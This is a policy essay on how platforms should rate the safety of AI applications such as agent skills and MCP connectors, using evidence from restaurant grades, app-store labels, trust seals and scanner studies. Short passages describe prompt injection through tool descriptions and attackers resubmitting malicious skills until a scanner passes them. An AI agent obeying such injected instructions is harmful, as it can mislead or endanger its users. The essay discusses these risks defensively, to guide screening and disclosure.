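A published rating protects people only if they see it, understand it and choose differently because of it. If 40 percent of users notice a warning, half of them understand it, and half of those who understand it pick something else, the warning stops 10 percent of installations. Developers also have little reason to improve a rating that changes so few customers' choices. The evidence below comes from restaurants and ordinary phone apps, so it can only suggest how people would respond to safety labels on AI applications.

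### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. Within a month, the county voted to require restaurants to display their hygiene grades. From January 1998, inspectors issued a card after every visit, with an A for a score of 90 to 100, a B for 80 to 89, a C for 70 to 79, and the score itself for anything lower. The county had inspected restaurants for years but had not displayed the results to customers. A platform that already vets applications faces much the same choice about whether to show users its ratings.

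In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie combined restaurant inspection results, quarterly revenue from sales tax records, and hospital admissions. Their main sample had 13,544 restaurants. Inspectors issued cards throughout the county, but each city decided whether restaurants had to display them, and inspections came at random times. So during 1998, some restaurants had to display a card, some could choose whether to, and some hadn't received one yet.

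Before restaurants displayed hygiene grade cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't change when its hygiene score did. Where restaurants had to display the cards, revenue rose by 5.7 percent for those with an A, or nearly $15,000 a year for an average restaurant. It rose by 0.7 percent for those with a B and fell by 1 percent for those with a C. Inspection scores rose by 4.4 points out of 100, after allowing for changes in the scoring rules. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20 percent.

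The higher scores did not prove that kitchens were cleaner. A large number of restaurants now scored exactly 90, and Jin and Leslie thought the most likely reason was that inspectors overlooked a violation to avoid giving a restaurant a B. They relied heavily on the hospital figures to show that hygiene had really improved.

### What is left of the result

The fall in illness became the best-known finding. Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide later adopted restaurant grading, and officials or commentators cited the finding in 61 percent of the debates that Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader examined in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). But when the researchers extended the hospital records to cover 1983 to 2009, they found another explanation for the fall.

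Southern California had just been through the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history, which peaked around 1994 and appeared to come mainly from a single ranch's eggs. Cases were already falling before Los Angeles introduced its restaurant grade cards, and egg producers had adopted stricter safety measures. Northern California had largely escaped the outbreak, so comparing Los Angeles with the rest of the state made the end of the outbreak look like an effect of the cards.

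Ho and colleagues tested this by applying the original method to the rest of Southern California as if its counties had introduced the cards in 1998, though none had changed its grading policy at the time. They found a fall of about 24 to 27 percent, the same range as in Los Angeles. In neighbouring Orange County, reported salmonella cases fell by 41 percent in 1998, twice as much as in Los Angeles.

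A reanalysis that compared Los Angeles with its southern neighbours and corrected a flaw in the original model no longer found the effect. The estimate is imprecise because the county had only a few hundred relevant admissions a year. For compulsory display, it is consistent with anything from an 18 percent fall in admissions to a 22 percent rise.

In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions had fallen relative to central and northern California. They agreed that the difference from the rest of Southern California was insignificant, but suggested that the Los Angeles policy might have affected the whole region. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that the region covers 55,000 square miles and that the supposed effect appeared everywhere in the first quarter of 1998.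 Most Los Angeles restaurants didn't have a card by then, so the eggs are a more convincing explanation for the fall in admissions.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores, so the cards are still good evidence that customers notice a simple grade and act on it, but not that fewer people fell ill. Similarly, to judge its safety labels, a platform would need to know whether fewer users had their data stolen, as well as how many switched applications.

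Leslie also thought a standard grade works less well when customers want different things, such as the cheapest health plan or the best care at any price, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005). Nobody wants a calculator app that steals passwords, but a parent and a crime novelist may disagree about whether a chatbot deserves a better grade for refusing to describe a murder.

### Scores on a screen

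A score on a web page may be easier to overlook than a card in a restaurant window. For *Digitizing Disclosure*, Dai and Luca (2018) worked with San Francisco and the review site Yelp to test two ways of showing hygiene scores. Simply posting the scores reduced purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12 percent relative to the others. According to the Manhattan Institute's *Restaurant Hygiene and Social Media*, the scores took up little space on the page, and users had to click to see a restaurant's full history.

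Yelp then added a pop-up alert shown only for restaurants in the bottom 5 percent. Dai and Luca found that the alert reduced purchase intentions by a further 9 percent. Restaurants with an alert also became less likely to receive a second one. The Manhattan Institute article attributes a fall of roughly 20 percent in reservations and deliveries to the alert, about the sum of Dai and Luca's two effects.

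Even if a warning on a malicious agent skill reduced installations by the same 20 percent, 800 of every 1,000 people who would otherwise have installed it would still do so. People may take malware more seriously than a dirty kitchen, but this is a strong reason not to replace a ban on malicious applications with a warning. Vercel risks such installations by letting people with a direct link reach skills that its registry has identified as malicious.

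Users can also notice a score and misunderstand it. *The Costs of Ambiguous Information Disclosure* reports that restaurants with high hygiene scores on Yelp lost customers relative to restaurants with no score on their pages. Two randomised experiments suggested that this happened mainly because people confused cleanliness with how healthy or tasty the food was. Simple explanations of the score reduced the problem.

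A label such as "Safety: 95" would be ambiguous on a chatbot's page. It could refer to malware, privacy or how often the chatbot refuses requests, and someone who took it to mean frequent refusals might choose a less secure competitor. "No malware found" covers less but is harder to misread.

### Privacy labels in app stores

Apple's app store has required privacy labels since December 2020 and Google's since 2022. Developers fill them in, so they aren't safety ratings by the stores, but they show how users respond to standardised risk information on an app's page.

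Many users don't seem to notice safety labels. *Data Safety vs. App Privacy* (Lin, Birrell and Juneja, 2023) cites earlier interviews with 24 iPhone users, most of whom didn't know the labels existed. In their own interviews, Lin and colleagues showed labels to 12 iPhone and 12 Android users. Most of the Android users missed important information because they didn't open the collapsed sections, even though they were in a study about the labels. If an app collects four or more types of data, Google's short label names only two and gives the number of others.

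Different formats also affect users differently. Xiang, Pei and Yue (2025), in *Exploring the Effectiveness of Google Play Store's Privacy Transparency Channels*, showed 190 Americans simulated pages for a dating or news app. Google's data safety section was the easiest to use, the privacy policy was the most informative, and the technical list of permissions raised the most concern about privacy. However, the researchers had cut the policies down to the relevant passages, an advantage they wouldn't have in a store. One of the originals ran to more than 8,000 words.

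People who do see a label say it affects their choices. Balash, Ali and colleagues, in *I would not install an app with this label*, ran an online experiment with 1,505 participants in 2023. Many details on Apple's labels, such as the collection of financial information linked to the user, made participants see an app as riskier and less worth installing. But the researchers showed participants the labels, so the experiment didn't test whether people notice them on their own, and participants gave up nothing by saying they wouldn't install an app.

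Market data also suggest that users respond to labels. Bian, Ma and Tang (2023), in *The Supply and Demand for Data Privacy*, compared iPhone apps with the Android versions of the same apps as developers added Apple's labels at different times. After an app got a label, weekly downloads of the iPhone version fell by 14 percent and revenue by 15 percent, relative to the Android version. The effect was larger for apps that collected more data. According to Jin's (2023) slides about the paper, it covered the top 10,000 apps in the United States and the top 10,000 in nine other countries, from January 2020 to August 2021. *App Privacy Label Disclosure and Demand (2022)* also found that demand for top iPhone apps fell when their labels disclosed more sensitive data collection.

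A fall of 14 percent is hard to reconcile with the interviews. If half of users knew about the labels, 28 percent of those users would have had to reject an app they would otherwise have downloaded. The interviews covered only 24 people, so they may understate how many users see the labels. Other changes may also have contributed to the fall. In April 2021, Apple began requiring apps to ask permission before tracking users across other companies' apps, which made it harder for developers to find new customers through targeted advertising.

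A large store could get clearer evidence of whether safety labels affect which AI applications people install by showing the labels to a random half of its visitors. It would need about 13,500 visitors in each half, a tiny fraction of the App Store's weekly traffic, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the installation rate from 10 to 9 percent.

### When a label reassures too much

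Frik, Mitra and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Bite-Size Data Safety Details a Healthy Diet for Android Telehealth App* that data safety sections often made people more confident in their expectations of what an app would do with their data, but did not necessarily make those expectations more accurate. They asked 855 people about one of ten medical apps, first after they read its description and again after they read its data safety section. Participants had to stay on each page for at least 90 seconds. The researchers then compared the answers with tests of the data the apps actually sent.

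Some users also misunderstand who creates a label. Frik and colleagues cite two interview studies in which some participants thought the app store had created the privacy labels or helped to create them. Users may therefore trust a developer's unverified statement as if Apple or Google had checked it.

A missing label can reassure people too. In Los Angeles County cities where restaurants could choose whether to display their hygiene grade cards, an A raised revenue by only 3.3 percent, and restaurants with a B, a C or no card did not do detectably worse. Jin and Leslie suggest that news coverage had led diners to think the cards were compulsory everywhere. Diners who saw no card may have assumed that the inspector hadn't come yet and that the restaurant was probably fine. Economists' theory of unravelling predicts the opposite, that customers will treat a missing label as bad news.

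Nobody surveyed the diners, so the explanation is a guess, but the same thing could easily happen on an AI platform. Someone who sees a connector in an official directory, or an uploaded skill with no warning banner, may assume the platform has tested it thoroughly.

Platforms can reduce this problem by replacing blanks with words such as "not tested". Google's privacy label states when an app shares no data, while Apple's omits the heading for a type of use that doesn't apply. Lin and colleagues found that users noticed Google's explicit statement more readily.

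### Warnings that are usually false alarms

A platform that warns about every possible danger may teach users to ignore its warnings. In Liu and colleagues' survey of agent skills, the first scan flagged 4,287 skills, but only 157 of them were confirmed malicious. If a registry had put a warning on every flagged skill, only about one warning in 27 would have marked a confirmed malicious one.

If a user ignores ten of these warnings on randomly chosen skills, there is a 69 percent chance that none of the skills is malicious, in which case the user learns to disregard the warnings. Even if one is malicious, the user may never find out.

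If the registry warned only about the 762 skills that also set off an alarm in testing, about one warning in five would be for a malicious skill. The chance that a user could ignore ten warnings without encountering a malicious skill would fall to 10 percent. But the other 3,525 suspicious skills would carry no warning, and some might be dangerous in ways the test didn't trigger. A platform with enough staff can avoid much of this trade-off by reviewing the 762 skills by hand and banning the malicious ones.

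The Yelp alert worked when it appeared for only one restaurant in 20. The trial doesn't show how quickly people would have stopped paying attention if most restaurants had carried one. Users may be more likely to ignore Claude's reminder that a "Community" connector has passed only automated checks, because it appears for all such connectors and gives them no reason to worry about one more than another.

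### Security teams, consumers and AI agents

A company's security team may choose applications for thousands of employees, so it can justify spending an hour on a safety report. The team needs to know which version the platform tested, when, how, and what it found. A single grade would omit these details, which let a hospital and a design studio apply different standards to the same application. The team can use these reports to make a list of approved applications, so employees don't have to read anything.

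A consumer looking for a photo editor won't read a long safety report. The platform should ban applications that no informed user would want and reserve prominent warnings for a few serious risks. For other risks, it could use a few short labels that name the harm and link to details.

The platform could also hide lower-rated applications unless the user changes a setting. Much like a ban, this would protect people who never notice a label, but someone making birthday cards on an old laptop could still find a cheap application. It wouldn't protect people harmed by someone else's use of an application, because a user looking for an undressing app would change the setting.

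An AI agent that picks its own tools can read every field for hundreds of applications in seconds, so it doesn't need a coarse label designed to save attention. It may also respond to small differences in risk more consistently than a person would. But someone has to specify how much risk the user accepts, so the user or employer should set rules in advance, such as never installing a tool that can delete files without asking first.

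An agent may also believe a false claim that an attacker puts in a tool's description, such as "this tool has passed every safety check", or follow instructions hidden there. The platform should therefore publish its ratings in separate fields that developers can't edit, and tell agents to rely on those fields instead of the description. If a tool needs human approval, the platform should block the installation until a person approves it, because a warning banner doesn't help if only the agent sees it.

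Suppose a calendar connector shows no sign of malicious code but can delete events and send data to any website. The platform could present these findings in three ways.

| Who chooses | What the platform shows |
|---|---|
| Security team | The version and test date, the tests and their results, the code that can delete events, and every outside address contacted during testing |
| Consumer | "Can delete your events and send your calendar to other websites", shown before installation |
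| AI agent | Separate fields for malware found, ability to delete data, access to outside websites, version tested and test date |

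## Whether the ratings are accurate and honest

A safety rating helps users who follow it only if it is accurate. It may be wrong because of a mistake in the original check or because the application has changed since. A platform that earns more when its ratings are generous may also inflate them on purpose.

### What a flag means when most applications are safe

Suppose a platform checks 10,000 applications, 200 of which are unsafe. Its check catches 90 percent of the unsafe ones and wrongly flags 5 percent of the safe ones. It flags 670 applications, 180 unsafe and 490 safe, and passes 20 unsafe ones. Only 27 percent of the flagged applications are unsafe. The check is fairly good, but safe applications outnumber unsafe ones 49 to 1, so even a low error rate on the safe ones produces many false alarms. Passes are wrong far less often, since only about 1 in 467 of the applications that pass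 is unsafe.

If the platform bans every flagged application, it removes 2.7 safe ones for each unsafe one. That is still the right policy if an unsafe application does more than 2.7 times as much harm as a safe one does good. An application that empties bank accounts would easily do that much harm, but a note-taking application that asks for slightly too much access probably wouldn't.

If the platform publishes the flag instead, nobody loses a safe application, but the 180 unsafe ones stay on the list. The label "unsafe" would be false for 73 percent of the flagged applications, so an accurate label would be "about one in four applications with this result is unsafe."

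A graded score can improve on both policies if the platform has more information to base it on. Suppose the platform runs a second check on the 670 flagged applications, with the same error rates as the first and independent mistakes. The second check flags 162 of the unsafe applications and about 25 of the safe ones. The platform can ban these 187 and list the other 483 with a warning that about 1 in 27 is unsafe.

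| Policy | Safe applications removed | Unsafe applications still listed | Chance that a listed application is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban every flagged application | 490 | 20 | 0.2% |
| List everything and publish the flag | 0 | 200 | 27% with a flag, 0.2% without |
| Ban after two flags, warn after one | 25 | 38 | 4% with a warning, 0.2% without |

To state such odds, the platform has to measure its mistakes, and false alarms are much easier to count than misses. If reviewers examine 100 flagged applications by hand and find 27 unsafe, the true share of unsafe applications among all those flagged is probably between 19 and 36 percent. If they examine 100 that passed, they will find no unsafe ones 81 percent of the time, which leaves the platform with little idea of how many it misses.

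### Scanners for agent skills

Malicious agent skills seem to be much rarer than 1 in 50, which makes false alarms a bigger problem. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 safe skills. For scanners that use a language model, the table gives the results with whichever of three models worked best. The last column applies the error rates to a registry where 157 in 98,380 skills are malicious, the share Liu and colleagues reported.

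| Scanner | Malicious skills missed | Safe skills flagged | Flags that would be right in such a registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| skill-vetter | 7.0% | 6.3% | 1 in 43 |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | 13.9% | 8.5% | 1 in 62 |
| skill-scanner (Cisco) | 4.9% | 17.8% | 1 in 118 |
| SkillSpector (NVIDIA) | 5.8% | 22.2% | 1 in 148 |
| skillscan-security | 14.9% | 50.4% | 1 in 372 |

A registry that banned everything Cisco's scanner flagged would catch 149 of the 157 malicious skills and remove more than 17,000 safe ones. The sixth scanner, ClawHub's own set of fixed rules, flagged none of the 591 safe skills but caught only 7 percent of the malicious ones. Even its flags might often be wrong in a real registry, because a test on 591 safe skills can't rule out a false alarm rate of 0.5 percent, which would mean nearly 500 false alarms for every 12 malicious skills caught.

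The safe skills in the test may not be typical, since some came from collections of supposedly malicious skills. But false alarms are probably common on ClawHub too, where SkillSpector advised against installing 46 percent of the skills whose reports Yang and colleagues collected.

Human judgements also differ. When Yang and colleagues re-examined the 157 skills that Liu and colleagues had confirmed as malicious, they agreed that 95 were malicious. They considered 34 harmless and 28 risky or suspicious, but not clearly malicious.

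The most common cause of false alarms was access to passwords, keys or local files that the skill needed for its job. One scanner blocked a phone-call skill for sending a key back to the service that had issued it. When scanners that use a language model missed a malicious skill, they had usually detected the malicious behaviour but then dismissed it or rated it too mild to block. This caused 64 to 90 percent of misses, depending on the scanner. If a platform published a scanner's findings as well as its verdict, a careful reader could catch some of the malicious skills that the scanner missed.

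Some verdicts also depend on luck. In three runs on the same set of real-world skills, Tencent's scanner changed its verdict on 64 percent of them and NVIDIA's on 57 percent. If a malicious skill had a 30 percent chance of passing each scan, an attacker who submitted it five times would get at least one pass 83 percent of the time. A platform should count earlier failures against a skill instead of judging each submission on its own. Constantin (2026) reports in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* that a harmless test skill has passed several scanners.

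### When scanners disagree

A second scanner helps most when it looks for the same danger as the first but makes different mistakes. Scanners often look for different dangers, however. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 ClawHub skills. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of the skills, but all three flagged only 468, and 82 percent of the flagged skills were flagged by only one.

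VirusTotal, which scans for known malware, flagged 73 percent of the skills that ClawHub's final review judged malicious. SkillSpector, which examines a skill's instructions and powers, flagged only 7 percent of those skills but 75 percent of the ones judged suspicious. A single score that averaged the two would not show users whether a skill contained malware or merely had a lot of power. A language model carried out the final review using the scanners' results, so the review isn't an independent standard.

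*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared ClawHub's scanners with two human reviewers, who judged 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The scanners caught between 22 and 61 percent of the skills that the reviewers thought deserved a flag, and the reviewers agreed with between 51 and 75 percent of the scanners' flags. The reviewers would also have flagged about 24 percent of the skills that no scanner had flagged. The sample came from only 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly, so these rates may not hold for the whole registry.

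*Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reached a very different result. The researchers took 2,887 cases in which two scanners had flagged a skill, and used a language model to compare each skill with the software project it came from. Only 15 cases, or 0.5 percent, still looked suspicious. The true number may be higher, because an attacker could build a respectable-looking project around a malicious skill.

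The two studies measured different things. Xiong and Zhang's reviewers flagged any definite concern that deserved a person's attention, while Holzbauer and colleagues looked for malice. A flag may be right most of the time as a sign that someone should take a look, but wrong 99 times in 100 as a claim of malware. A platform therefore can't state its error rate until it has decided what the label means.

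There is less evidence on connectors. Many of them use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI agents to call outside tools. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) tested two existing scanners on 130 MCP servers with known vulnerabilities, and each missed at least 64 percent. Cisco's scanner also flagged safe tools because it relied on their descriptions instead of their code. The paper's new scanner missed 8 percent and raised no false alarms on 130 safe servers. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) reports that reviewers confirmed 124 of 150 findings from another new scanner.

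Scanners often look better in their makers' own tests. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) describes one that caught 93 percent of malicious skills and raised no false alarms on 270 safe ones. But the researchers generated the safe skills to contain no malicious behaviour, and they acknowledge that this affects the result. Honest skills in a real registry often read keys and run commands, which leads scanners to misclassify them.

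### Why a rating ages

A rating describes the version that the platform checked. The developer of a wrapper app such as Chat & Ask AI can switch to a different model, or the model's maker can update that model, without changing the app that the store reviewed, so a chatbot that refused every dangerous test prompt in June may answer some of them in September.

Connectors change often. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that 55 percent of the tools in MCP servers' initial versions had been changed or removed by the latest versions. Tools can also start behaving differently without a new version number. *ProbeID* (2026) sent the same requests to tools on 16 servers several times over about eleven weeks, and seven tools began giving different answers although the servers' recorded versions stayed the same. One of the seven reports current conditions, so its answers should change, but a platform that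 checked only version numbers would have missed all seven changes.

An update can also make a tool more powerful without breaking anything. In *SchemaCaps*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) describe how Desktop Commander's command tool gained an option to choose which program interprets the commands. Old requests still worked, but a safety rule written for one interpreter may not restrain another. The researchers surveyed eight products that use or scan such tools and found none that asks users for approval again when a tool starts accepting more kinds of input, though they couldn't determine this for two.

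Asking users to approve every change would probably teach them to click "approve" without reading. Across 604 releases of 39 servers, that policy would have required 2,004 approvals, while asking users only when a tool may have gained power would have required 645. Neither policy detects a tool that changes its behaviour while its description and inputs stay the same.

Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, measured how quickly entries in the official MCP registry change. About 12 percent changed within 30 days and 19 percent within 89, while three quarters of those observed often enough never changed. In the example of 10,000 applications, if 12 percent of those that passed changed within a month and one change in 100 made an application unsafe, 11 would become unsafe, in addition to the 20 unsafe ones the check missed.

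Bharti found that rechecking only the 5 percent of entries that had changed most in the past would catch about 20 percent of the later changes to existing servers' descriptions, so a platform that did this to save money would miss most of them. Bharti recommends rechecking an entry whenever its text changes and checking the whole registry periodically. The study tracked only text, so for safety the periodic check should also test what the tools do.

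Automatic rechecks can be cheap. At the prices in Yang and colleagues' study, skill-vetter with a small open model could scan all 65,175 skills that ClawHub listed in June for about $76. The same scan with GPT-5.4 would cost about $33,000 and be less accurate. A platform that rechecks can show the date and version with each rating and replace an outdated rating with "not checked since the last update".

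### When the platform gains from a generous rating

A platform that earns money from listings has a reason to let more applications pass, and users would find it hard to notice if it did. If the platform in the first example quietly passed a third of the applications it had flagged, the number of unsafe applications it approved would rise from 20 to 80. But someone who installed ten approved applications would still have a 92 percent chance of getting only safe ones, compared with 98 percent before.

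The platform may also favour its own products. *Failing The Kids It Claims To Protect*, by NCOSE, an American group that campaigns against sexual exploitation, cites a 2019 *New York Times* article which found that Apple had removed or restricted 11 of the 17 most downloaded apps for parental control and limiting screen time. Apple, which has its own Screen Time feature, said at the time that the apps used a device-management technology that put privacy at risk. That may well have been true, but the removals also hurt Apple's competitors. Outsiders can judge such a ban only if they know what the test was and whether the platform's own product would pass it.

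Some platforms publish bad ratings for skills made by people connected to them. The skills.sh registry showed a "Fail" for a skill from Vercel's own labs, and Koc and colleagues report that ClawHub rated a TV remote-control skill by a known OpenClaw maintainer "suspicious". Neither registry mentions charging for listings, so they may have less to lose from publishing bad ratings than an app store would.

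Apple's review was also an issue in the lawsuit that Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, brought over the App Store's terms. Apple's lawyer questioned a witness about sexually explicit games on Itch.io, a game store available through Epic's own store. In the *Epic v. Apple order* (2021), the judge couldn't say whether the games were as bad as Apple suggested, because nobody had submitted their store pages. But she wrote that the exchange illustrated problems with "stores within stores", including conflicting guidelines and "the difficulty of reviewing materials hosted by third parties".

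This supports Apple's case for reviewing apps centrally, but it isn't evidence that Apple's reviews are accurate. The same point applies to AI. An app that offers thousands of user-made chatbot characters is a store within a store, and one rating can't describe them all. The exchange also shows that a competitor has good reason to look for a platform's mistakes.

According to the order, Apple and Google generally charged a 30 percent commission in 2021, or 15 percent for small developers, while Epic charged 12 percent. A store that removed an app would therefore lose $3, $1.50 or $1.20 on each $10 purchase. A lower commission gives the store less reason to be lenient.

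### Trust seals on untrustworthy sites

The clearest evidence that safety badges can mislead comes from websites. TRUSTe gave sites a privacy seal to show visitors. Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* used safety ratings from a company called SiteAdvisor to examine more than 500,000 popular sites. Of the sites with TRUSTe's seal, 5.4 percent were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 percent of the rest. The difference remained after allowing for a site's popularity and, roughly, its type.

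In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman argues that sites with a TRUSTe seal were less trustworthy than the rest because TRUSTe issued seals without much checking and less trustworthy sites were keener to get one. A dubious site may gain a lot from a seal that would do little for an honest, well-known shop. TRUSTe would have had to reject 55 percent of the untrustworthy sites it approved just to make sealed sites as trustworthy as the rest. Edelman found a better result for BBBOnline, a competing seal with somewhat stricter requirements.

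TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion, saying that 12 percent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every site it certified had to make changes first. But outsiders can learn little about strictness from a rejection rate unless they know how many applicants deserved to fail. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. TRUSTe and SiteAdvisor also measured different things, so a site could keep its privacy promises and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

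The FTC (2015), the American consumer protection agency, settled a complaint against TRUSTe, which issued seals to websites it certified. The FTC alleged that between 2006 and 2013 TRUSTe failed more than 1,000 times to carry out the annual rechecks it had promised. The seals looked the same whether or not TRUSTe had rechecked the site. TRUSTe had to pay $200,000, less than $200 for each alleged missed recheck, and the order forbade it to misrepresent its certification process.

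An AI platform can avoid much of this self-selection by checking every application, as Apple does, or by itself choosing which ones to examine more closely, as Anthropic does with connectors. Self-selection is a bigger problem for an optional badge that developers apply for, especially if the check is easy to pass.

### Age ratings that rest on developers' answers

NCOSE complains that Apple's age ratings, which look like the store's own judgement, rest on information from developers, who reach more customers if they play down the risks. It lists two AI companion apps, AI Friend and Chatti, that were rated suitable for children aged four and over. Some of the undressing apps that the Tech Transparency Project found in January were rated 9+. A wrong age rating can also defeat parental controls, which block apps based on their ratings.

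Apple's review guidelines require developers to answer the age-rating questions honestly, and Apple's reviewers can reject an app whose answers don't match its content. Apple has rejected apps from the Kids category, which shows that it checks some claims about children. But a reviewer who spends a few minutes with a companion app may not find out how it talks to a lonely child after a month.

In August 2025 another group, the Digital Childhood Institute, alleged in a complaint to the FTC that Apple approves age ratings it knows to be wrong. The examples don't show how common wrong ratings are. Apple could find out by having independent reviewers rate a random sample of apps, and it could publish how often they disagreed with the developers. Until then, "age rating based on the developer's answers" would be a more honest label than just "4+".

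### Checking the platform's checks

NCOSE wants independent reviewers to set the age ratings, as they do for films and video games. An outside rater has no listings to protect, but TRUSTe was also an outside rater. If developers choose and pay the rater, the rater has a reason to please them. If the platform pays, it can drop a rater that fails too many popular applications. A platform could reduce both problems by paying several raters the same fee and assigning each application to one of them at random.

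Outside raters also need testing. Beblow calls the review by Tenable's inspector "rigorous", but that is the vendor's own description. A buyer would learn more from the inspector's error rates on applications that someone else chose.

Publishing the method helps people interpret a rating. Xiong and Zhang recommend that registries show which scanner produced a result, its version and what it covers, instead of one authoritative badge. Outsiders can also easily lose the means to check a rating. During Xiong and Zhang's study, the public archive of ClawHub's skill files became inaccessible and the registry stopped supplying the text of users' comments.

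With management's agreement, an auditor can test a platform by submitting harmless applications with known faults, without telling the reviewers. If the auditor submitted 50 and the reviewers caught them all, the platform would probably miss fewer than 6 percent of applications with similar faults. An auditor should also check the records of promised rechecks, because the FTC said TRUSTe had not done all the rechecks it promised.

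Appeals can correct most of the false alarms. Suppose the developers of all 670 flagged applications in the first example appeal, and human reviewers decide 95 percent of cases correctly. The reviewers would restore about 466 safe applications and 9 unsafe ones. Restoring that many safe applications justifies the 9 errors if the faults are ordinary, but the platform should keep suspected malware off the list until the appeal is over. The platform can also learn from appeals which of its rules wrongly flag safe applications.

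*Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes a library of skills that does some of this voluntarily. The library publishes its scan results, including critical findings against 11 skills, along with a list of known false alarms and a way to contest findings. One known false alarm is a skill that uses its own key to call its own service, the same pattern that got the phone-call skill blocked. Its advice that users verify a finding before acting on it is reasonable for researchers, but most people choosing a photo app couldn't follow it.

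### How much detail helps attackers

Platforms have a good reason not to publish everything, because attackers who know exactly which patterns a scanner looks for can avoid them. But secrecy protects less when attackers can run the scanner themselves, and all six scanners that Yang and colleagues tested are open to the public.

Openness also let the researchers find out why the scanners failed. They rewrote the instructions for skill-vetter, and its overall score improved in eight of nine tests. In one test with GPT-5.4, the average number of false alarms among 150 safe skills fell from 66 to 9, and skill-vetter also missed fewer malicious skills. Attackers can learn from the same analysis, but a platform can combine it with information it keeps private, such as an account's history of failed submissions.

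Publishing details of a safety check can help attackers evade it, but the risk depends on the details. If a platform publishes its error rates, test dates and the types of fault it checks for, attackers learn little that they couldn't find out by submitting an application. The exact test prompts would help them more, but the platform can publish even those once the test is over.

An unfixed flaw in an honest application needs the most care, since a detailed finding could show attackers how to reach its users' data. Holzbauer and colleagues found that strangers could have taken over seven abandoned software projects that supplied 121 skills. They registered the abandoned account names to prevent this and reported the problem to the registries. A platform can likewise tell the developer first and set a deadline for a fix. Meanwhile, it can warn users that the application may expose their data,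 without explaining how, or suspend the application if the danger is serious.

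## How liability and disclosure law change the choice

A platform that never pays for the harm its applications cause has little reason to look for unsafe ones. Courts and legislatures can change this by making it liable. The effect depends heavily on whether it is liable for harm from every unsafe application or only from those it knew were unsafe.

### What an expected payment does

In the earlier example of 10,000 applications, 200 are unsafe. The platform's check flags 180 of those and misses the other 20, and it also flags 490 safe ones. Suppose each listed application earns the platform $100 a year, each safe one is worth $1,000 a year to its users, and each unsafe one does $2,000 of damage. Suppose also that users ignore warnings, so publishing a rating doesn't reduce the damage.

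The table shows what each policy costs the platform in damages and lost income, excluding the cost of the check. In the last row, the law gives the platform a safe harbour, which protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. The platform then doesn't pay for damage caused by applications that it flagged and labelled as risky.

| Legal rule | Don't check | Check and ban flagged applications | Check, list everything and publish the results |
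|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $67,000 | $0 |
| Liable only for what it knew | $0 | $67,000 | $360,000 |
| Liable for all damage | $400,000 | $107,000 | $400,000 |
| Liable for all damage, with a safe harbour | $400,000 | $107,000 | $40,000 |

If the platform is liable only for what it knew, it does best by not checking. If it is liable for all damage, it checks and bans. The ban prevents $360,000 of damage but also removes 490 safe applications worth $490,000 to users. The platform bans anyway because it would pay for all the damage and receives only $100 from each application. With the safe harbour, it checks and publishes its ratings.

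### When liability improves screening

Hua and Spier (2024), in *Holding Platforms Liable*, model a platform that charges firms for access to its users and can spend money to find and block harmful firms. Harmful firms earn more per user than safe ones, and many are judgment-proof, meaning victims can't collect full compensation from them.

Suppose a safe photo app earns its developer $10 per user before the platform's fee, and a harmful one earns $12. One in ten users of the harmful app does $200 of damage to someone else, an average of $20 per user, and the developer can't pay any of it. The platform charges $10 per user, the most that safe developers will pay.

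Without liability, the platform earns $10 from each user of the harmful app, so it has no reason to look for the app. Society loses $8 on each of those users, the $20 of damage minus the $12 the app earns. If the platform has to pay $180 per victim, it expects to pay $18 per user, which turns its $10 gain into an $8 loss. Because its loss then equals society's, the platform spends the right amount on finding harmful apps.

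If the platform had to pay the full $200, it would lose $10 per user and spend too much. The $2 difference is the harmful developer's profit, which the model counts as a benefit to society but the platform ignores when it blocks the app. For malware, most people would give that profit no weight, and the full $200 would then be right.

Making developers pay for the harm their apps cause can reduce the need for checks. If they had to pay more than $20 per victim, the harmful app would be less profitable than the safe one, and the platform could drive it out by charging a $10 fee. The platform might still prefer a lower fee that kept both apps. But if one app in five were harmful, the platform would choose the $10 fee on its own once developers had to pay at least $40 per victim, which is a fifth of the damage. Platform liability therefore matters most when victims can't find the developer or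 the developer has no money, as with malicious skills published from new, anonymous accounts.

### When the platform spends or bans too much

Platform liability is less useful when the harm falls on users who understand it. Such users pay less in a store that checks carelessly, so the platform already loses money by checking too little. In the example, if the $200 of damage fell on users who could see how carefully the platform checked, and they took half of the damage into account, the platform should pay $160 per victim. If they took 90 percent into account, it should pay nothing. Above 90 percent, Hua and Spier find that the platform spends too much on checks even without liability, and liability makes the problem worse.

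If users can't see how carefully the platform checks applications, it can cut its checks unnoticed, so the right payment stays between $175 and $180 even if users take all the damage into account. Publishing reliable figures on what the checks catch and miss could replace some liability for harm to users, provided they understand the figures. Publishing them can't replace liability for harm to outsiders, because users who ignore that harm won't pay more for better checks.

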